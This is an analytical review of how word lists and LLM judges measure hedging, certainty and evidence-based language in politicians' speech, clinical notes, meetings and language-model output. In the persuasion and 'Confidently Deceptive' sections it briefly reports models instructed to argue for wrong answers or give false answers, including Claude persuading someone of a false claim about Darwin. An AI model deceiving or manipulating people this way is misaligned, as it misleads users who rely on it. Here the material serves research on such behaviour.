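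This isn't necessarily a mistake if the aim is to measure style. A politician who says there is no evidence of fraud is appealing to evidence just as much as one who says there is. But "I don't need evidence" also scores as an appeal to evidence, though it means nearly the opposite. Averaging ignores word order too, so "The evidence convinced me, not the feeling" and "The feeling convinced me, not the evidence" get the same score whatever the vectors are, because they contain the same words. A program that counts matches can at least check for a negation near each one, but a program that averages has no individual matches to check.

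Length also affects the scores. In the tweets, the number of characters had a correlation of 0.37 with the belief-speaking score and 0.42 with the fact-speaking score. This is probably because the oddities of single words cancel out in a longer text, which moves its average closer to that of any broad list. The effect could have distorted the study's trends, because Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017 and tweets became longer. Lasser and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts a tweet's score from its length, and subtracted the prediction:

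D′ = D − (a + b × length)

A positive D′ means that a tweet is closer to the list than is usual for a tweet of its length. The correction removes only the linear part of the relationship between length and closeness.

### Do the scores agree with human readers?

To check the scores, the researchers had 50 people rate 60 tweets for belief-speaking and fact-speaking. They counted a tweet as an example of a style if most raters gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5 for that style. The scores separated belief-speaking tweets from the rest with an AUC of 0.824, and fact-speaking tweets with an AUC of 0.772.

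These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tweets because of how the researchers chose the 60 tweets. Twenty were in the top quarter for belief-speaking and the bottom quarter for fact-speaking, twenty were the reverse, and twenty were in the bottom quarter for both. The sample had no tweets from the middle of either scale, where mistakes are most likely, and none that scored high on both.

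A second check used summaries of about 809,000 New York Times articles. The researchers expected science articles to be the most fact-speaking and opinion pieces the most belief-speaking, with politics in between. The table shows how far each section was from the average.

| Section | Fact-speaking | Belief-speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Opinion | +0.006 | +0.013 |
| Politics | −0.006 | −0.007 |

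The expected section scored highest on each scale, but politics scored lowest on both. Science also scored above average for belief-speaking, not far behind opinion. One explanation is that both lists contain many words about thinking and judging, while political news is more about events. A text that discusses ideas of any kind could then score higher on both scales than a report of a vote or an election.

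The tweets support the same conclusion. Both scores rose in both parties, especially after the 2016 election, and tweets with higher scores tended to express more negative emotion. Both scores were lower in tweets with more "analytic" language, as measured by LIWC. This negative correlation is odd for fact-speaking, although it was weak (−0.16).

Subject matter also affects the scores. "Trump", "Biden", "Democrats" and "Republicans" were among the words most typical of belief-speaking tweets, while "climate", "energy", "worker" and "trade" were typical of fact-speaking ones. One of the study's examples of belief-speaking is a tweet mocking the congressman Adam Schiff for his "boatload of bad intentions". The tweet attacks an opponent, but we can't tell whether its writer was sincere.

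### Belief-speaking and the quality of shared links

For their main result, the researchers tested whether the style of a politician's tweet predicted the rating of the website it linked to, allowing for differences between individual politicians. They matched about 505,000 links to ratings from NewsGuard, a company that gives each news site up to 100 points for practices such as correcting errors and not repeatedly publishing false content.

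Republicans' tweets with more belief-speaking tended to contain links to lower-rated sites, but Democrats' tweets showed no significant relationship between belief-speaking and site ratings. In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking tended to contain links to higher-rated sites, and this relationship was much stronger for Republicans.

The abstract may overstate the size of the effect. It reports that a 10% increase in belief-speaking goes with a drop of 12.8 NewsGuard points. This figure comes from a coefficient of −0.128, on a scale where 1 stands for all 100 points. But the coefficient applies to an increase of 1 in the similarity score, which is practically the whole range of scores in the study's graphs. If 10% means an increase of 0.1, the drop is only about 1.3 points.

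The average Republican's belief-speaking score rose by about 0.05 between 2011–2013 and 2019–2022, which would correspond to a drop of less than one point in the rating of their links. Republicans' links were rated 6.9 points lower than Democrats' even in tweets with average scores for both styles, so belief-speaking explains little of the gap between the parties.

The direction of the Republican result is more secure than its size. The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time removing seven random words from each list. The estimates varied by about 20%, but their direction never changed. It also stayed the same with two other sets of word vectors. For Democrats, however, the positive effect of fact-speaking disappeared with one of those sets, according to the preprint. With a different database of site ratings, belief-speaking predicted lower quality for Democrats too.

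The study is observational, so something other than belief-speaking may explain the link with low-quality sites. In a further analysis, negative emotion accounted for about two-thirds of that link among Republicans. Politicians who want to attack their opponents may both use the language of belief and share articles from partisan sites. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a tweet can link to a false article on a highly rated site or a correct one on a poorly rated site. Neither case shows what the politician believed.

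### The Evidence-Minus-Intuition score in Congress

Several of the same researchers later combined the two scores into one. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, applied the method to more than 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They made new lists, with 49 words for evidence and 35 for intuition, and learned the word vectors from the speeches themselves. After correcting for length, they standardised each similarity by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The Evidence-Minus-Intuition score, or EMI, is the difference:

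EMI = z(evidence similarity) − z(intuition similarity)

Standardising sets the collection's average score to zero, so a positive score means only that a text leans towards evidence more than the average text in the collection does. The researchers interpret a positive score as a prevalence of evidence-based language. This is misleading, because the scores would not change if every speech had leaned further towards evidence by the same amount.

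The new intuition list includes "guess", "gut" and "believe", but also "lie", "fake news", "dishonest", "phony" and "propaganda", which people mostly use to accuse somebody else. A speaker who presents good evidence that a rival has lied will therefore score closer to intuition on this scale.

The paper's own examples show that the score can be a loose measure of the concept. In one speech with a positive score, a senator asks how a table will be laid out, and a speech with a negative score is a tribute to a congressman who had died. Neither speaker is choosing between evidence and intuition as a way of finding the truth.

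The validation was better than the one for tweets. The researchers drew 592 passages from all parts of the scale, in every decade and from both parties, and collected more than 4,500 ratings. The overall AUC was 0.79, but it ranged from 0.60 for the decade starting in 1889 to 0.94 for the one starting in 1989. These values are rough because each decade had only about 40 passages, but they suggest the score is much less reliable for some periods than others. Before the 1970s, average EMI was lowest in the Congress of 1899–1901, which falls in a decade with an AUC of only 0.61.

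EMI rose from the 1940s to a peak in 1975–1976 and then fell to the lowest level on record. The AUC was above 0.9 for most of the decades around the peak and the early decline, so this part of the trend has better support. As EMI fell, income inequality rose, the parties grew further apart, and Congress passed fewer laws. Aroyehun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.948 between EMI and inequality two years later, but any two things that move steadily over the same decades will be strongly correlated. EMI still predicted later inequality in their models that accounted for earlier inequality, but this doesn't show that the language caused it.

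### Public replies and German politics

Lasser and colleagues studied only what politicians write. Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues (2025), in *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies*, asked whether the public answers in the same style. They returned to the original lists and subtracted the standardised belief-speaking score from the fact-speaking score. In 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets, replies tended to lean towards the same style as the tweet they answered. The relationship was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.075. It also held when the same person replied to both kinds of tweet from the same politician, so differences in who replies to each style don't fully explain it.

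To test whether the tweets caused the difference, the researchers ran an experiment with 394 people. They had the language model Claude write belief-speaking and fact-speaking versions of posts on ten political issues, and each participant replied to one version per issue. The replies again followed the style of the post, averaging +0.18 after fact-speaking posts and −0.18 after belief-speaking ones.

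The researchers call this "contagion" between conceptions of honesty, but a simpler possibility is that people pick up words from the post they are answering. Someone who replies "What data?" to a post about data will probably score higher on fact-speaking, even if the reply is sarcastic. Because the method compares vocabulary, it can't easily distinguish adopting a style from repeating its words. Carrella and colleagues stress that neither style is tied to the truth, and that people can use fact-speaking to disguise falsehoods.

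Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, translated the evidence and intuition lists into German. They had 47 people rate 113 candidate words and kept 86 after adjusting for the number of tests, which the original study did not do. They calculated EMI for 4.5 million tweets by politicians and 59,170 speeches in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2015 to 2025.

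Between the first and second halves of this period, average EMI fell from 0.027 to −0.035 on Twitter and from 0.205 to −0.147 in parliament. The change was very small on Twitter, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but more than a quarter of a standard deviation in parliament. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had the lowest average on Twitter and nearly the lowest in parliament. Around the 2017 election, when the AfD first won seats in parliament, EMI there fell sharply for parties across the spectrum.

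Many of the declines remained after the researchers controlled for topic, so it is less likely that they occurred only because politicians had started discussing other subjects, such as immigration. However, the researchers say they cannot attribute the changes to the AfD's arrival alone, because the period also included the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

The German scores agreed less well with human judgement. EMI had an AUC of 0.72, while the separate intuition and evidence scores had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.59, the latter not far above chance. The human raters also agreed little with each other. The reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging several people's ratings raised these figures to 0.62 and 0.65.

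Agreement was low partly because the passages were only 10 to 50 words or word pieces long, but it also suggests that readers don't share a clear idea of what makes a short text evidence-based. Like simple counts, the scores work better as averages over many speeches, which is how Saleth and colleagues use them, than as measures of a single speech. A 2026 study has since extended EMI to parliaments in seven countries and added ratings by language models.

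### What would change for a language model?

No study on arXiv appears to have used these lists to measure how language models write in ordinary use. The closest is the experiment by Carrella and colleagues, who scored posts that Claude wrote. But the researchers asked Claude to write both versions of each post, so the scores reflect those instructions and don't show which style Claude would have chosen or what it believed.

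A related paper, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), examines how models respond to belief phrases in users' messages, not how often models use such phrases themselves. Models can fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false, and how well they do depends on whether the user writes, for example, "I think" or "I suppose".

Calculating EMI for a million chatbot answers would be easy, but the scores would have to be interpreted differently from politicians' scores. Politicians choose their style with voters and party leaders in mind, so a change in style may reveal something about their aims. A model's style depends heavily on its training and on the prompt. If a developer trains a model to avoid "I feel" and mention research more often, its fact-speaking score will probably rise, even if it handles evidence no more carefully than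 before. A difference in scores between two models could therefore come from a single decision about tone.

Belief-speaking raises a harder problem because it assumes a speaker with beliefs, and it is disputed whether language models have any. Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by defining belief through behaviour, as *The MASK Benchmark* does, but they still need to measure belief separately from the text whose style they are scoring.

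In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers told models to give false answers and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. A model might report a low probability only because it had been told to answer falsely, so the researchers showed the same model the question and answer again, without the instructions, and asked for a new estimate. They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "True" and "False". A study of belief-speaking in models could use similar checks to find out whether "I believe" introduces claims that the model also endorses elsewhere.

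The lists would also need new validation, because "test", "proof", "sample", "search" and "verify" count towards fact-speaking but are everyday terms in programming and mathematics. A reasoning trace that repeats "let me verify" would probably score high even if the model never checked anything. A model helping a user write a wedding speech would probably score low for reasons unrelated to honesty.

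Scores from Congress would be a poor baseline too, because EMI is relative to the texts used to standardise it. Researchers would have to compare models on the same tasks and have people rate a sample of the answers, including plenty from the middle of the scale. They could also check whether each source a model cites exists and supports the claim. That would test the claim more directly than the website ratings used for politicians, which measure a site's reputation.

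## What have word lists found in the output of language models?

In several word-list studies, language models hedged less than people in the same role when persuading strangers, writing medical notes or running a meeting. Other researchers have used word counts to argue that models are overconfident about pictures or make scientific writing sound more certain. The conclusions about confidence are often less reliable than the counts, because the texts also differed in length, style or purpose.

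### Persuasion

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a person or a language model. Each question had two answers, and the persuader was secretly told to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could earn one for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

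To find out why the models were persuasive, the researchers counted Hyland's hedges in about 10,000 chats and divided the count by the number of words. Humans hedged roughly 40% more often than the models. The researchers suggest that the models were persuasive partly because they expressed more conviction.

The 40% is a difference in hedges per word, and the models wrote more words. Claude averaged 70 words per question, DeepSeek 51 and humans 14. If the 40% holds for Claude alone, a quiz taker would have read about three and a half times as many hedges from Claude as from a human persuader, despite Claude's lower rate. The count can't show whether the rate or the total affects a reader's impression.

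The two groups also wrote under different instructions. The models' prompt told them to be "very concise and straight to the point" and not to use disclaimers, which probably explains some of their directness. Instructions can have a large effect on hedging. When *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a top journal, they strengthened the claims in all 45 trials, partly by removing hedges. Models can also hedge more than people in other kinds of writing. *Saying More Than They Know* reports about twice the density of "performed" markers in model-written texts as in texts by human experts or non-experts.

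The difference is even less likely to reflect internal confidence, because the researchers gave both human and model persuaders the correct answers to all questions except those about future events. A person who knew that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* but wrote "it's probably The Scream" may have been trying to sound friendly, as if they were guessing too.

The lists themselves add errors in both directions. The listed hedges include "about", "should" and "would", so "You should pick True" counts as hedged. In one chat, Claude tries to convince somebody that Darwin didn't sail on the *Beagle*, and explains the supposed confusion by saying that Darwin "wrote about beagles in his research". This "about" also counts as a hedge.

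The researchers used a list of eight "maximizers", including "absolutely" and "totally", to detect extreme certainty. The list doesn't include "definitely", although the paper mentions it as an example of a maximizer. The models wrote "definitely" eight times in the paper's eight sample chats with models, while the human persuaders in the four other samples never used it. These are too few chats to support a general conclusion, but the lists may have missed much of what made the models sound sure.

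The density of hedges didn't predict whether people followed the persuader, so the evidence that hedging affected persuasion is weak. Compliance rose with the density of maximizers, by about 10 percentage points for each additional maximizer per 100 words. But Claude used only 0.15 more per 100 words than humans did, or about one extra in a whole quiz, and this accounts for about 1.5 points of its advantage in the researchers' statistical model. The researchers warn that maximizers may stand in for some other feature of the text. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude did but was less persuasive.

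The count supports the narrower conclusion that these models used fewer of Hyland's hedges per word when told to persuade people in short messages. To show that the models sounded more confident, researchers would need readers' ratings, ideally of messages of similar length.

### Clinical notes

Some doctors use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial systems with the final notes at University of California Health, using 62,811 pairs of note sections.

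Their list has 536 terms from two earlier collections, one of which came from a study of uncertainty in clinical documents. Three reviewers labelled the effect of each term on certainty:

| Effect | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toward greater uncertainty | 386 | "likely", "maybe" |
| Neutral | 104 | "conclusion", "atypical" |
| Toward greater certainty | 46 | "definitely", "always" |

The reviewers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.72. But they labelled terms, not uses of those terms in notes, so the figure doesn't show how often a match expresses uncertainty. The study also counts all 536 terms as hedging. If a doctor changes "pneumonia" to "definitely pneumonia", that counts as adding a hedge, although a separate score for direction would record a shift toward certainty.

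The main analysis covers passages that doctors reworded. The drafts of these passages contained 6,990 matches and the doctors' versions 10,381, an increase of 49%. In 4,803 sections, doctors added hedging to reworded passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all hedging from the passages they reworded. The researchers conclude that editing tended to make the notes more uncertain.

Much of the increase occurred because the text got longer. The reworded text in each section grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words to 5.45, so matches per 100 words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. In the sections with at least one match before or after editing, the rate fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3. The sentences that doctors added had about 3.1 matches per 100 words, close to the rate in the drafts.

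A raw count may still be better for some purposes. If a doctor changes "has viral infection" to "likely has viral infection", the diagnosis is less certain no matter how many other words the doctor adds. But the total doesn't show how many of the new matches were changes of this kind.

The score for direction has a similar problem. Of the 6,568 sections with relevant changes, 3,440 became more uncertain and 2,516 more certain. The list has eight times as many terms for uncertainty as for certainty, so a passage that simply gets longer will tend to score as more uncertain.

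The clearest evidence comes from individual replacements. Doctors changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, which weakens a claim. But the other eight of the ten most common replacements involve the word "or" or "if", such as "possible" to "or" and "or" to "if". Both words are on the list, even though a sentence like "Return if the fever gets worse" expresses no doubt about a diagnosis.

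The drafts may have been overconfident, though the study doesn't establish this. Software that summarises a conversation can lose the speakers' hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed more conversational hedges than it added formal ones. Doctors could be restoring doubts they had expressed aloud, but in earlier interviews, clinicians also described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection.

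*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that weakening a claim can correct an exaggeration or add a doubt that isn't in the source. Researchers could tell these cases apart by comparing a sample of edits with the recordings and test results.

### Meeting facilitation

In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of simulated meetings in which four people designed a remote control. They selected 199 remarks by the project managers who ran the meetings. For each remark, they gave the model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the five preceding turns and asked it to write a remark of its own.

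One of their measures is "empathy-and-hedge lexical density", the share of words in a remark that are on a list of empathy terms and hedges. The managers scored significantly higher than Llama, so a reader who saw only the name of the measure might conclude that they were more empathetic. The separate counts show the opposite:

| | Managers | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per remark | 23.5 | 38.5 |
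| Empathy matches | 3 | 30 |
| Hedge matches | 116 | 94 |
| Empathy matches per 100 words | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Hedge matches per 100 words | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Llama used ten times as many empathy terms as the managers and about six times as many per word. The managers had a higher combined score because they hedged more, with hedges making up 116 of their 119 matches. Khan and colleagues recognise this and interpret the result as a difference in hedging, not in empathy. Separate scores would have avoided the problem by showing that Llama scored higher on empathy and the managers scored higher on hedging.

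The median score was zero for both the managers and Llama, so at least half of each group's remarks contained no word from the list. The significant difference between the groups comes from the minority of remarks that did contain one.

The way the researchers chose the managers' remarks may also have raised the count. Their program searched for signs of facilitation, such as questions, phrases like "how might" and, in longer remarks, modal verbs. Most lists of hedges include modal verbs such as "might" and "could". The researchers didn't apply this filter to Llama's remarks.

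When the researchers kept only the 73 pairs of similar length, the difference was about as large as before but no longer met their threshold for significance. Because they had much less data, the loss of significance is only weak evidence that length explains the result.

The count indicates that these managers used more listed hedges per word than one small model did. It is weak evidence of how sure they were, because a manager who says "Maybe we could start with the budget" may have already decided to do so.

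### Unanswerable questions about images

In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise questions that have no answer. They collected 300 pictures of impossible scenes, mixtures of animals and objects, and fictional characters, and wrote five questions about each picture. One question was about what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The models could answer or abstain, and were asked for a one-line justification either way.

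The researchers then counted words in the justifications. They classified "is", "are", "shows" and "clearly" as confident, and "might", "likely", "could" and "suggests" as hedges. The paper gives these totals:

| Confident words | Count | Hedges | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 2,033 | "suggests" | 222 |
| "are" | 739 | "could" | 166 |
| "shows" | 142 | "likely" | 123 |

The confident words outnumber the hedges by almost six to one, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. But the confident words include "is" and "are", which are among the most common verbs in English and appear in both confident and doubtful statements, so almost any description of a picture would look certain by this method. For example, "It is unclear what the horse is eating" contains two "confident" words and none of the hedges in the table.

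The prompt made the problem worse by giving the models five examples of how to say that a question has no answer, including "The answer is unknown" and "It is impossible to answer". All five contain "is", so a model that copied one into its justification would have appeared more overconfident.

Excluding "is" and "are", the hedges in the table outnumber "shows" by 511 to 142. The models weren't necessarily being cautious, because one of the hedges, "suggests", often introduces evidence. For example, one model wrote in a justification that an object had a fish tail, "suggesting aquatic properties".

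The researchers also gave the models 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers. Comparing the justifications for the two sets would have helped, because "is" would not have affected the comparison if it were equally common in both.

The models' abstention rates are better evidence of overconfidence. When the prompt offered four wrong answers and the option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 48% to 74% of questions, depending on the type of picture. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 14% to 34%. All three models often answered when they should have abstained, though newer models have since replaced them.

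Abstention rates on unanswerable questions also need to be compared with those on ordinary questions. Without the four options, the small model LLaVA abstained on more than 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 97% of the ordinary ones.

### Summaries of research

AI systems can often read a scientific paper's abstract but not its full text, which may be behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, examined whether abstracts state results more strongly than the rest of the paper. He used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, instead of a word list. For each article in a set from eight journals, the judge rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion stated the main result.

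In six of the journals, including those on healthcare and chemistry, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. In the humanities and social science journals, the strength of the claims differed little between sections. Thelwall concludes that a model that has seen only the abstract may be too confident about a finding and pass this confidence on to users.

This is plausible. If the discussion says that a treatment "may help some patients" and the abstract says that it "helps patients", somebody who reads only the abstract will miss the caution. However, the judge always had the full article, and Thelwall didn't test a model on the abstract alone, so the study shows a difference in the source material but not its effect on a model's answers.

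Thelwall considered a comparison with human readers unnecessary because his question was how models interpret the text. That is reasonable, but the ratings come from a single model and may reflect more than wording. He notes that the topic could influence the ratings, for example if a model treats mathematical results as certain.

There is some evidence that models react to hedging in papers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote 504 papers in a confident style, added hedges to these versions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review them. All three gave lower scores to the versions with added hedges. They also gave lower scores when the researchers added boosters to doubtfully worded versions, so more confident wording didn't always help. A review score measures how a model rates a paper, which is different from how confidently it would repeat the result.

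Scientists may be hedging less in their abstracts as they write with AI. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 44,946 papers from four AI conferences, submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Using a list based on Hyland's work, the researchers found that hedges in abstracts fell by 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The researchers suggest that writing with AI makes scientific prose more confident.

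Listed hedges clearly declined, but the cause is uncertain because nobody knows which of these authors used a language model. Some of the change could also reflect differences between research communities, since about a third of the later papers come from ICML and EMNLP, while the earlier ones come only from NeurIPS and ICLR.

Hedging was also declining before ChatGPT. Thelwall cites a study that found hedges became less common in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. They found that the prose started to become denser before language models were available, and they conclude that AI sped up this change. Researchers could measure AI's effect on hedging by comparing drafts by the same authors before and after editing with AI.

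### Do the researchers test their lists?

Most of these studies compare groups, such as models and people or earlier and later papers, so they depend on errors being about equally common in both. That assumption is safer in the clinical study, which compares two versions of the same passage, than in the persuasion study, where the groups wrote in very different styles. *VisionTrap* has no second group, so no comparison can offset the effect of counting "is".

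None of the papers on persuasion, clinical notes, meetings and visual questions reports checking what a sample of the matched words meant in context. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts ignore context and that one of their lists may be unreliable because it includes common words such as "so", "right" and "well". Zhou, Guo and colleagues measured agreement about the terms on their list but not about how doctors used them.

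Such checks are possible even in large studies. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* made one before settling on its list of hedges.

In their study of meetings, Khan and colleagues tested a trained classifier meant to detect how directive a remark was. They compared its labels with human labels for 100 remarks from the meetings. Agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02), so they left the measure out of their conclusions. They describe no similar test for the list of hedges and empathy terms.

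## Why does a matched word often mean something else?

A program that searches for listed words can make two kinds of error. A false match, which lowers precision, is a listed word that doesn't express what its category implies. A miss, which lowers recall, is an expression of doubt or certainty that the program fails to count. Both are common because a word's meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, and sometimes on whose opinion the sentence describes.

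Suppose people ask a chatbot when a bridge opened, and a researcher scores the replies with a simple word list. Its boosters include "clear", "certain", "everything" and "definitely", its hedges include "I think", and it has no rule for negation.

| Cause of error | Reply | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It's not clear that the bridge opened in 1964." | Booster "clear" | False match for certainty, miss for doubt |
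| Several senses | "A certain number of bridges opened in 1964." | Booster "certain" | False match |
| Modifier | "Almost everything in the archive points to 1964." | Booster "everything" | False match for certainty, miss for doubt |
| Scope | "I think the bridge opened in 1964, replaced a ferry and cost two million pounds." | Hedge "I think" | Correct for the first claim, misses for the other two |
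| Attribution | "The mayor was certain that the bridge would open in 1964." | Booster "certain" | False match |
| Echo of the prompt | "You asked whether it definitely opened in 1964. The records give 1965." | Booster "definitely" | False match |
| Unlisted words | "1964 is what comes to mind." | None | Miss |

The last reply is from the prompt that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses to find hedges, and the others are invented.

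Negation distorts a combined score such as net stance the most, because the program counts a doubtful phrase as confident instead of leaving it out.

### How context changes a match

Many common hedges have a second everyday meaning, as "about" does in "We need to talk about Mark" (Ulinski and Hirschberg, 2019, *Crowdsourced Hedge Term Disambiguation*). Ulinski and Hirschberg searched a collection of forum posts for 117 possible hedges. "About" made up 2,124 of the 20,683 matches, so misclassifying this one word could affect a tenth of them.

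People who label text by hand can also treat a word as a hedge wherever it appears. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023) reuses nearly 24,000 clauses from conversations between students tutoring each other. Earlier annotators had labelled virtually every clause containing "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!", and two new annotators had to recheck those clauses.

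A hedge's scope can be several claims or only part of a sentence, and matching the word doesn't show which. In the reply about the ferry, "I think" makes all three claims tentative but adds only one match. A fourth claim under the same "I think" would lower the number of hedges per 100 words without making the speaker any more confident. In "The bridge opened in 1964 and may have cost two million pounds," only the cost is in doubt, but a program that flags every sentence with a hedge would mark the opening date as doubtful too.

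Attribution errors can occur when a speaker describes what somebody else believes. Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg (2018), in *Using Hedge Detection to Improve Committed Belief Tagging*, give the example "Channel 6 said it could rain tomorrow", which doesn't reveal whether the speaker expects rain. The forum posts they studied contained 256 reported beliefs of this kind and only 193 beliefs that the writers themselves held tentatively. Attribution is probably common in chatbot answers too, since people often ask for summaries. If a model writes "The authors suggest that the drug works", the word "suggest" may not signal any uncertainty about what the authors suggest.

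Ignoring every marker that also occurs in the user's message would remove echoes, but it would also discard some markers that are part of the model's own claims. If the user asks "Was it definitely 1964?" and the model replies "It was definitely 1964", the model is repeating the user's booster and also using it to express certainty.

Some expressions of doubt contain no word that a typical list would include. Raters recruited by Tao and colleagues gave "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance" an average confidence of 35 out of 100. They gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" an average of 55. A list with "might" but without "cannot confirm" would match only the second sentence, even though the raters found it more confident. A researcher could add "cannot confirm", but the list would then also match "I cannot confirm your booking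 without a card number", which expresses no doubt.

### Chen's study of four public speakers

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) argues that errors like these can produce a strong statistical result that is completely false. The study uses 85 YouTube interviews from 2016 to 2026 with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. A language model removed the interviewers' words from the automatic subtitles, leaving 32,625 sentences.

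Chen wanted to know whether the speakers sounded more certain when they were more negative. For each month, the program counted negative words such as "crisis" and "debt", boosters such as "absolutely" and "never", and hedges such as "maybe" and "might". The model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite then labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The table shows how strongly negativity correlated with emphasis and with hedging from month to month.

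| Speaker | Months | Emphasis, word list | Emphasis, LLM | Hedging, word list | Hedging, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

According to the word list, all four speakers used more boosters in months when they were more negative. Chen repeated the analysis with LIWC's certainty words and with Hyland's boosters, and again found a significant positive correlation for every speaker. Across the three lists, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

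With the LLM's labels, none of the correlations between negativity and emphasis was significant. Instead, Wood, Rogoff and Zeihan hedged more sentences in their more negative months. Chen concludes that the lists had only picked up the emphatic words people use for serious subjects, and that pessimistic speech goes with hedging.

To find out why the methods disagreed, Chen examined the 547 sentences by Dalio that contained at least one booster. The LLM agreed that 324 were emphatic but gave a different label to the other 223 (40.8%), calling 135 of them hedged and 88 neutral. Chen discusses five of the relabelled sentences:

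| Words in the sentence | Why the list is wrong |
|---|---|
| "never absolutely totally confident" | Dalio is denying that he is confident |
| "a certain body" | "Certain" means "particular" |
| "sort of clear" | "Sort of" weakens "clear" |
| "I think for everyone" | "I think" presents what follows as an opinion |
| "almost everything" | "Almost" allows for exceptions |

### Do the correlations hold up?

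The word-list correlations have a more basic problem than the meaning of the words. Chen wanted to correct for the length of the interviews, and the paper prints this formula for a month's score:

score = matches × 30,000 / average characters per video

The matches come from all the videos in a month, but the formula divides by the length of only one average video. This is the same as

score = (matches / total characters) × 30,000 × number of videos

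A month with more videos therefore gets higher scores in every category. Suppose each interview is 30,000 characters long and contains 20 negative words and 6 boosters. A month with one interview would score 20 and 6, while a month with five would score 100 and 30. The two scores would be perfectly correlated even though the speaker's style never changed.

In reality, the rates of negative words and boosters vary too, which weakens the effect. If they vary independently of each other and of the number of videos, the formula should still produce a correlation of about

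r = v² / (v² + c² + v²c²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the number of videos per month, divided by its mean, and c is the same ratio for each of the two word rates. Dalio gave 35 interviews over 21 months, with five in the busiest month, so v must be at least 0.53. If c were 0.2, the formula alone would produce a correlation of about 0.85, the same as Chen found for Dalio. If c were 0.4, it would still produce about 0.58.

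This may not explain everything. Zeihan has the highest correlation on Chen's own list but gave only 16 interviews over 12 months, so the number of videos could vary less. The published analysis may also have used a different formula from the printed one. Chen plans to release the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

If the printed formula is right, it also accounts for two other findings. It would raise the correlation between negative words and hedges, which was about as high as the one for boosters. It would also make all three lists agree, assuming Chen scored them the same way. Chen takes their agreement as evidence that counting words is at fault, but with this formula the lists would agree even if every match were correct.

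The LLM's scores are percentages of sentences, so the number of videos doesn't inflate them. When Chen switched from the list to the LLM, both the labels and the scoring changed, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.851 to 0.206 is due to better labels. Dividing the list's matches by the total number of characters would give a fair comparison.

The LLM results are also imprecise because they cover so few months. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.59 for Dalio's correlation of 0.206, and from about −0.59 to 0.67 for Rogoff's 0.063. Neither correlation is significant, but the intervals don't rule out a fairly strong relationship between negativity and emphasis.

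Chen's own check on single sentences contradicts the paper's headline. Doubao and GPT-5.4 each labelled the same ten random samples of 100 sentences from the four speakers. These were the average correlations within the samples:

| Negativity with | Doubao | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 0.183 | 0.124 |
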